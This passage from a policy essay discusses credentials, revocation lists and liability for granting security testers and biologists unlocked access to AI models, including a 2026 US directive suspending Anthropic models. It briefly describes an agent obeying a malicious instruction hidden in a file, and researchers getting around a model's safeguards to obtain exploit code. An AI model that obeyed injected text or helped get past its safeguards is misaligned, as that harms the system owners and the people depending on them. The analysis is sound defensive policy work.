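*Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025) describes how the register could publish that decision. The list is a row of ones and zeros, one for each credential. A zero in position 48,213 of the revocation list means that Mensah's credential is valid, and a one means that the register has revoked it. A second list can record suspensions. The register can reverse a suspension but not a revocation, so suspension is the better response to a report that may be wrong.

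The standard list has 131,072 positions and takes up 16 kilobytes. It compresses to a few hundred bytes if the register has revoked only a handful of credentials. A provider can easily download the whole list every hour.

Hourly updates remove only the last part of the delay. Before that, someone has to notice the misuse, the provider has to report it, and the register has to decide what to do. If the register took months to resolve the case, as nursing boards typically do, updating the list hourly would make little difference. Suspension by the provider and temporary suspension by the register are therefore more urgent than faster list updates.

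A provider should also not treat every revoked credential as proof of misconduct. If someone stole the register's signing key, the register might have to revoke thousands of credentials, even though the testers who held them had passed their examinations. Publishing the reason for each revocation would prevent this confusion, but it could expose private information about the holder.

### What the issuer and the provider learn

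Dublin Core notes that with an ordinary "sign in with" button, the company handling the login knows which services a person visits. But the register doesn't need to know where Mensah uses her credential. Providers download the whole list, so the register can't tell whose status they are checking.

This protection is weaker if the register has only 300 members, because Mensah has fewer people to hide among. A provider that has seen her credential can also keep watching her entry after she closes her account. Longley and colleagues suggest reissuing credentials every three months or so, each time with a new position in the list. They acknowledge that a dishonest issuer could still track people by giving each person a separate list, and that an issuer and a provider could secretly compare records.

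A misuse report shows the register which provider Mensah used and roughly what she asked for. The provider and the register should both explain this in their terms before anyone applies, and say how long they keep the reports.

### Where the checks can fail

Every check in Mensah's case has a weak point. A provider can reduce each of them, but some risk remains:

| Weak point | Defence | What the defence leaves open |
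|---|---|---|
| Colleagues share one account | A hardware key for each person, and alerts for unusual patterns of use | Colleagues in the same office can lend each other a key |
| A thief takes over an open session | Short sessions, and a new signature for each job | The thief can act until the session ends |
| Someone works under a borrowed identity | In-person proofing, and unannounced live checks later | The real owner of the identity may be cooperating |
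| The issuer revokes too late | Suspension by the provider, and frequent list updates | Misuse that nobody has noticed |
| An AI agent does something the holder didn't intend | A short-lived permission of its own, for one target | The agent can still do damage within that permission |

Some of these defences already exist. Anthropic's developer platform rejects a request if the user's company login session or an automated system's temporary access token has expired, according to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*.

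Borrowed identities are harder to deal with. North Korean IT workers take remote jobs under other people's names to earn money for their government. In October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced actions against schemes of this kind that had affected more than 70 US companies. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*, reported that the employers included cybersecurity companies and that prosecutors accuse two Americans of helping the workers earn more than $3 million.

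Courts have already sentenced people in similar cases. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a scheme that used at least 80 stolen identities to get jobs at more than 100 US companies. One of the two men pleaded guilty in a scheme whose targets included a defence contractor, according to the department's *New Jersey Man Pleads Guilty to Participating in Scheme to Generate Revenue*. The department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme That Generated Income* covers a separate case, in which a man received five years in prison for his part in selling stolen identities that workers used to get jobs at 40 companies. These numbers come from schemes that investigators uncovered, so they don't show what share of remote workers use a false identity.

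The kinds of employers involved are worrying for an AI provider, because a cybersecurity company or defence contractor could well qualify for unlocked access and then give it to its own staff. If one of those staff members were working under a borrowed identity, the provider would never have examined them, and the employer would simply confirm the false identity it had already accepted. For the most dangerous tiers, a provider should therefore verify each user's identity itself or pay someone independent to do it. That would catch many people using a stolen name, but it could miss someone whose accomplice takes the identity check and then hands over the work.

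### AI agents that act for a tester

Mensah may have an AI agent make all her requests, working through the night. Sporny and colleagues allow one party to hold a credential about another, as when a parent holds a child's. Dublin Core adds that a machine can be a holder. Mensah could therefore technically give the agent her credential, but this would be a mistake because the agent would have all the access she is entitled to for the rest of the year, and the provider couldn't tell its requests from hers.

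Giving the agent its own permission would be better. Mensah would use her security key to sign a statement that this agent may test mail.example.com until 6 a.m. and may not pass the permission to other agents. The provider would record Mensah's name and the agent's with each request and hold Mensah responsible for the work. If the agent needed to test a second machine, it would have to wait for her to sign again.

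These limits wouldn't prevent every accident, even if the provider confined the agent to that one machine. The agent might misunderstand an instruction, or follow a malicious one hidden in a file on the server, and delete the company's mail while staying within its permission. Someone at Harbour Testing should monitor the agent while it runs and be ready to stop it.

### A student-scale prototype for biologists

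*Know Your Researcher Bio* (Chew, 2026) combines many of these pieces in a prototype for biology. Chew, who lists a Cornell University affiliation, built it at a hackathon in April 2026, and all of its applicants are invented. It resembles "Know Your Scientist", but the researcher carries a signed credential from one service to another, so services don't each have to rely on a university to vouch for the user.

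A human reviewer examines an applicant once and approves them for particular uses. The researcher can then show the credential to an AI tool, a company that sells synthetic DNA, or a machine that makes DNA in the laboratory. None of them sees the original application. Each checks the following, in this order, and refuses access at the first failure:

1. The request has the right format.
2. The signature is valid.
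3. The issuer is on the list of trusted issuers.
4. The issuer has a record of the credential.
5. The revocation list is recent and shows no revocation or suspension.
6. The credential has started and has not expired.
7. The person presenting it is its holder.
8. The reviewer approved the use the person is asking for.

A service can then apply its own rules, such as sending a doubtful case to a person. The service refuses access if its revocation list is more than five minutes old and it can't get a new one. This is sensible for a DNA machine, but a short failure at the issuer could lock out every researcher who depends on it. A provider could accept an older list for low-risk work.

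The prototype passed all 22 of its tests of these checks and correctly routed all eight invented applicants. Chew wrote both the software and the tests, so the results show that the software follows its own rules but, as Chew acknowledges, not that it would classify real applicants correctly. The main tests also simulated the proof that the user was the credential's holder instead of using a real security key.

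The prototype's log leaves out prompts and DNA sequences to protect users' privacy. An investigator could see that a researcher had used a tool, but not what the researcher had submitted. A provider would need separate records of the requests, with strict rules about who could read them.

The prototype assumes a single trusted issuer. Chew leaves open three questions that better cryptography wouldn't resolve: who should be allowed to issue credentials, how applicants could appeal, and what happens when countries disagree about who qualifies.

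### The extra work for large firms

Under Anthropic's current system, an approved company gets access only after an administrator chooses or creates a workspace, adds the approved users and attaches the programme to that workspace. Some programmes don't work in the default workspace. Only the organisation's administrators and owners can see or manage the approvals. The platform flags workspaces that fail a requirement and suggests fixes.

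Permissions for individual jobs would add to this. If Harbour Testing had 60 testers who each started two jobs a month, it would need 120 permissions a month. At ten minutes each, these would take 20 hours, plus whatever time clients took to sign. The firm would also have to cancel access when a job finished early or a tester left.

Most of this could be automated. A testing firm already records its clients, targets, dates and staff, so its booking system could prepare each permission for the client to sign, and could cancel it when the job changes. The firm's staff directory could reissue each employee's credential every week until they leave. A large firm can afford to build these connections, but a firm with three testers would need ready-made software or a simple web form.

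## The case for giving outside bodies the decision, and the objections

So far, outside bodies have mostly supplied evidence for a provider to weigh. A bolder proposal is to let them decide who gets unlocked access. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. Providers are poor judges of applicants because they have commercial interests, publish too little about their criteria and offer weak appeals.
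2. Outside bodies know the applicants better.
3. Outside bodies can discipline a person across all providers.
4. One portable credential costs less than many separate applications.
5. Outside bodies should therefore decide who gets access.

### Who chose the Mythos users

The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 is good evidence for the first premise. Anthropic chose the model's first users itself. Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* that by June, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. It also pointed out that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI make money from dangerous capabilities while keeping them away from criminals. A security vendor refused access may also lose business to a rival that has it.

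*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse a rejected applicant has. It calls for AI companies and governments to publish shared access standards, which is a more modest proposal than letting certifiers choose the users.

Anthropic has since addressed part of this complaint by listing the kinds of proof it accepts, but it still judges reapplications itself. OpenAI still doesn't say which professional credentials count.

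Outside bodies have commercial interests too. North Carolina's dentists used their licensing board against cheaper competitors, and certifiers that compete for fees have a reason to be lenient. A provider at least suffers when it approves the wrong person, since misuse of its model can bring bad publicity, lawsuits and government restrictions. But it has little reason to care about wrongful refusals, because each one loses it only one customer. Providers' commercial interests are therefore a good argument for published criteria and an appeal to somebody outside the company. A provider could offer both and still make the initial decision.

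The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* recounts that in late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 organisations to 120, partly because of the risk of misuse and partly because Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve more users without slowing the service for government agencies. When capacity is short, somebody has to choose among qualified applicants. A certifier can confirm that a hospital's security team and a bank's are both competent, but not which should get access first. A public body with stated priorities would have a better claim to make that choice than a certifier or a company with shares to sell.

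Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that access limits concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies. It accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but argues that the effort would be better spent making computer systems harder to attack. Handing the decision to one certifier would only move that power to the certifier. The paper also cites an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, are six to nine months behind the best closed ones. If that is right, a certifier that took a year to set up would start by guarding capabilities that were already public, and would be useful only if it were ready for the next model.

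### What only the provider sees

The second premise mostly holds for an applicant's background. A university knows whether a biologist has a project that needs virus design, and a bounty platform knows which server a researcher may test. A provider usually learns these things second-hand.

But only the provider sees what people do with the model. The register that certified Grace Mensah, the fictional tester, learns of her attack on the hospital only because the provider reports it. The provider also knows more about the capabilities it is unlocking. Permission to write exploits might mean help with one component in spring and a complete working attack by autumn, under the same certificate.

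A supporter of outside decisions could reply that the provider should share its records with the outside body. That is reasonable for a serious incident. Sharing everything would be slow and would expose clients' weaknesses and unpublished research to another organisation, which would need staff to read it all and security good enough to protect it. The provider needs the power to suspend Mensah without asking first, regardless of who approves her.

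### One ban at every provider

When one provider bans a user for misuse, the user can apply to another. If every provider relied on the same outside body, that body could prevent this by withdrawing the user's credential. No provider can do this alone, so it is the most distinctive advantage of outside bodies.

The same power makes mistakes worse. Suppose legitimate testers use the same five providers, and each provider wrongly bans 1% of them, independently of the others. If each ban applies only at the provider that issued it, almost nobody loses access to all five. If a ban by any one provider applies at all five, 4.9% of legitimate testers lose access to all five (1 − 0.99⁵). If a single outside body decides for all five and is as accurate as one provider, 1% do.

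On these numbers, one careful decision-maker is much safer for honest users than a blacklist anyone can add to. In practice the providers would make some of the same mistakes, which would narrow the gap. But even 1% is a serious problem if the people affected can no longer do their jobs.

Providers could keep much of the benefit by sharing facts instead of bans. They could send each other the kind of report that Mensah's provider sent to the register, adding whether the user disputes it, and each could then decide for itself. Reports should expire after a fixed time, and users should be able to see and challenge them. Some misusers would still find a provider willing to take the risk, so immediate suspension by all providers may be justified for the most dangerous biology.

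### When one credential is cheaper

A portable credential saves a firm time only if enough providers accept it. Suppose a separate application to each provider takes 10 hours, while a shared credential takes 20 hours to earn and 2 hours to present to each provider. With two providers, separate applications take 20 hours and the credential takes 24. With three, the credential takes 26 hours instead of 30, and with ten it saves 60 hours.

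Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the main providers of unlocked cyber access, so replacing their separate checks with one credential could save little at first. It would save nothing if providers required the credential on top of their own checks, as Google did when it required addiction clinics to get LegitScript certification before it approved them. Fees would also burden freelancers more than consultancies.

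A provider could start by accepting another organisation's identity check and proof of employment, since these rarely depend on the model. It could then ask applicants only what they want to do with the model. That would avoid much of the repeated work without requiring all providers to agree on who should get which tier of access.

### Why the conclusion doesn't follow

The four premises show that outside bodies should supply facts, help set criteria and hear appeals. They justify giving those bodies the final decision only if the bodies can judge a new model's dangers and respond to misuse as well as the provider can. No existing issuer has shown that it can. Even "Know Your Scientist", which gives universities most of the decision, leaves monitoring and suspension to the provider.

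One objection is that a provider that makes the final decision can ignore everyone else. It could approve a large customer that a certifier had rejected, or suspend a critic and never explain why. But a contract could limit that power. It might, for example, let the provider suspend anyone immediately but require it to give reasons within three days, and let an outside panel order it to restore access. The panel would need to see the relevant records in confidence.

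Setting up such a system would take time, and RUSI concedes that standards bodies often move slowly. It suggests that providers and governments start by agreeing on basic disclosures, a common vocabulary and published criteria, and leave formal standards for later.

### The executive order and the Fable directive

In June 2026 the US government became the first outside body to decide, in practice, who could use a leading model, though its formal policy was much milder. Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June, set up a voluntary framework for AI models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models the framework covers. Developers can give the government access up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" and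 work with it to choose those partners. By its own terms, the order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

Ten days later, on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own employees, from using two models. These were Fable 5, which was on general release, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model offered to selected defenders with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

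The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. If that finding is right, the government withdrew a model from hundreds of millions of people over a capability they could already get from other models. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

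Access then came back in stages:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 June | The Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" |
| 26 June | OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 preview to partners approved by the government, at the administration's request |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide |
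| Early August | The administration finished the voluntary framework but did not publish it |

Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported the two decisions of 26 June in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. OpenAI said it did not think this kind of government approval should become the long-term default, according to RANE (2026).

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a company that has just seen the government shut down a rival's model can't freely refuse a "voluntary" request. The argument is persuasive, although the think tank is a critic of the administration and accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. RUSI adds that a company negotiating alone is easier to pressure than one that can point to a standard the whole industry follows.

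Secrecy makes the problem worse. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the framework, but smaller companies may not know what it requires. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview largely left out open-source developers. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described trusted partner status as possibly one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. Lobbying for that status has thus followed the lobbying for Mythos, and applicants now have to persuade officials as well as companies. Moving the decision outside the provider did not produce published criteria or a way to appeal.

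### Nationality before credentials

The directive made no exception for skill, good conduct or permission from a system's owner. If Mensah were British, she would have lost access on 12 June even if she had passed a passport check and a practical examination, and had a clean record and a signed contract for the mail server. The ban would not have covered an American with none of these, although Anthropic's shutdown cut off Americans too.

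After the June approval, a tester's employer could have mattered more than her certificate. *Trump Admin Clears Anthropic's Mythos AI for 100+ US Orgs* (Park, 2026) reports that the approval covered more than 100 US organisations, including their non-American staff. A foreign tester at an approved company could return to Mythos 5, while an equally qualified tester at a London firm had to wait.

Nationality is also a poor guide to where a model's answers end up. The R Street Institute points out that people can disguise their location and that nothing in the directive stopped an American from forwarding answers to a foreigner. A provider that checks passports could enforce such a rule on its approved users more easily than on the general public. But Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warns that the provider's customers may also have to control access by foreign employees and contractors, and by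 internal tools or AI agents that send prompts to the model automatically.

A professional certifier can't protect its members from a rule like this and can only tell them that a valid credential doesn't guarantee access. A provider should say the same in its terms.

### The legal position in December 2026

No public export rule now bars foreign nationals as a group from Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The 30 June letter ended the licence requirement, including for foreigners inside the United States, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Noqta, a less established source, reports that the controls can return under the letter if "circumstances change" or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

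The government never published the directive's legal basis. According to Just Security, it was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence. Lawfare called the legal framework "facially plausible". Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. A Harvard Law Review essay questions whether the rule fits, because the directive targeted the models themselves and someone who merely could use a model has not yet received any technology. The controls ended without a court ruling on the question, so the government could try the same approach again.

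A new export rule that took effect on 19 November covers computing hardware. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence to provide significant computing power from advanced chips to companies based in China and certain other countries. The rule doesn't appear to restrict a foreign tester who sends prompts to an American model.

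The voluntary framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know about it, including which models it covers. A company left off the list of trusted partners can't sue under the executive order, because the order creates no enforceable rights. Just Security notes that making the system compulsory would require authority from a statute. Congress has not passed one for this purpose.

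### Who pays when a certified user causes harm

Courts do not appear to have decided a case about harm by a user whom an outside body had certified for an AI model. Older law answers some of the questions. The table mainly describes American law, which varies by state:

| Situation | Fairly settled | Still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| A certified user attacks someone | The user is liable and may go to prison | Whether the provider also owes the victim compensation |
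| A certifier was negligent | Some certifiers have had to answer to people who relied on them | Whether a victim who had never heard of the certifier could sue it |
| A provider refuses a qualified person | Private companies can usually choose their customers, within discrimination law | Whether a leading model is important enough to require a fair hearing |

A provider's contract can require a customer to cover the provider's losses, as OpenAI's does for institutions in its biology programme. But the contract doesn't bind a hospital that the customer attacks, because the hospital never signed it. To win a claim against the provider, the hospital would have to show that the provider owed it a duty of care and that the attacker's deliberate crime did not break the causal link between the provider's carelessness and the harm.

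The widow of Robert Stevens, the first person to die in the anthrax letter attacks, sued the US government for failing to secure its anthrax. In 2008 the Florida Supreme Court held that a laboratory handling such dangerous material owes the public a duty of reasonable care to prevent its unauthorised release. The government settled for $2.5 million in 2011 without admitting liability. A victim of AI misuse could argue that a provider has a similar duty when it gives users access to virus-design capabilities, but it is very uncertain whether a court would treat a model's answer like anthrax spores.

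Checking credentials would probably help a provider show that it had taken reasonable care, unless it had ignored signs that the issuer was careless or the user was dangerous. A court is unlikely to find that a company took reasonable care if it saw an attack and waited for a certifier to act, which is another reason for a provider to keep the power to suspend access.

Whether a certifier is liable for harm caused by what it approved depends on the jurisdiction. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of Good Housekeeping, whose seal of approval she had relied on when she bought them. In *Marc Rich v. Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), Britain's highest court refused to make a ship inspection society pay for cargo lost after its surveyor let a damaged ship sail. A hospital attacked by a certified tester would have a weaker claim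 than the shoe buyer, because it hadn't relied on the certificate. The AI provider had relied on it and so might have a better claim against the certifier than the hospital would, though any disclaimer the provider had accepted could limit that claim.

Some lawmakers want certification to affect liability directly, but so far their proposals cover AI developers, not users. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that a Californian bill to shield certified developers from lawsuits failed, while Connecticut has enacted a pilot in which certification helps a company in court without fully protecting it. LawAI shares Sexton's worry about who pays the certifiers, and prefers compulsory liability insurance because insurers lose their own money if they misjudge a risk. Providers could similarly require anyone who certifies their users to carry insurance. A small professional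 body might struggle to buy it, but a provider could use the price to help judge how risky the insurer thought the body's decisions were.

### Wrongful refusals, competition and privacy

People who are refused have fewer legal remedies than victims. Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve the right to turn applicants away, and a court will normally respect that. California, where both companies are based, has an exception that could matter. In *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life* (2000), an insurer removed a doctor from its list of approved physicians under a contract that required no reason. The state's supreme court held that the doctor might still be entitled to a fair procedure if the insurer was so powerful that removal would significantly impair an ordinary doctor's ability to practise.

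A tester who had lost access to one model would find this hard to prove while other models were available. The case would be much stronger if providers shared a blacklist or all relied on a single certifier. The main attraction of outside bodies is their power to discipline people everywhere, but that power might also bring a legal duty to give them a hearing first.

Competition law allows companies to set common standards, but not to use them to shut out rivals. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), people connected with a manufacturer used their positions in a standards body to suggest that a competitor's boiler safety device was dangerous. The US Supreme Court held the standards body liable, even though it had not approved of the scheme. A body run by established testing firms would risk the same liability if one of its reviewers blocked a start-up. It is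 less certain how a court would treat a shared list of banned users, but it would probably consider the providers' combined market power, whether the criteria were necessary for security, and whether banned users had a chance to respond.

Privacy law limits what the organisations can tell each other. In the European Union, a private body generally needs specific legal authority to process criminal records, so a certifier can't simply copy the checks behind HackerOne Clear. The EU also restricts significant decisions made entirely by software. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if another company relies on it heavily. A certifier that automatically scored testers might therefore be legally responsible for a refusal even if the provider made the final choice.

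In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people see and dispute background reports that companies use for purposes such as hiring. It is unclear whether the Act would cover a shared file on misuse of AI models. That may depend on who compiles the file and what providers use it for. A provider could offer the same rights in its contract without waiting for a court to decide.
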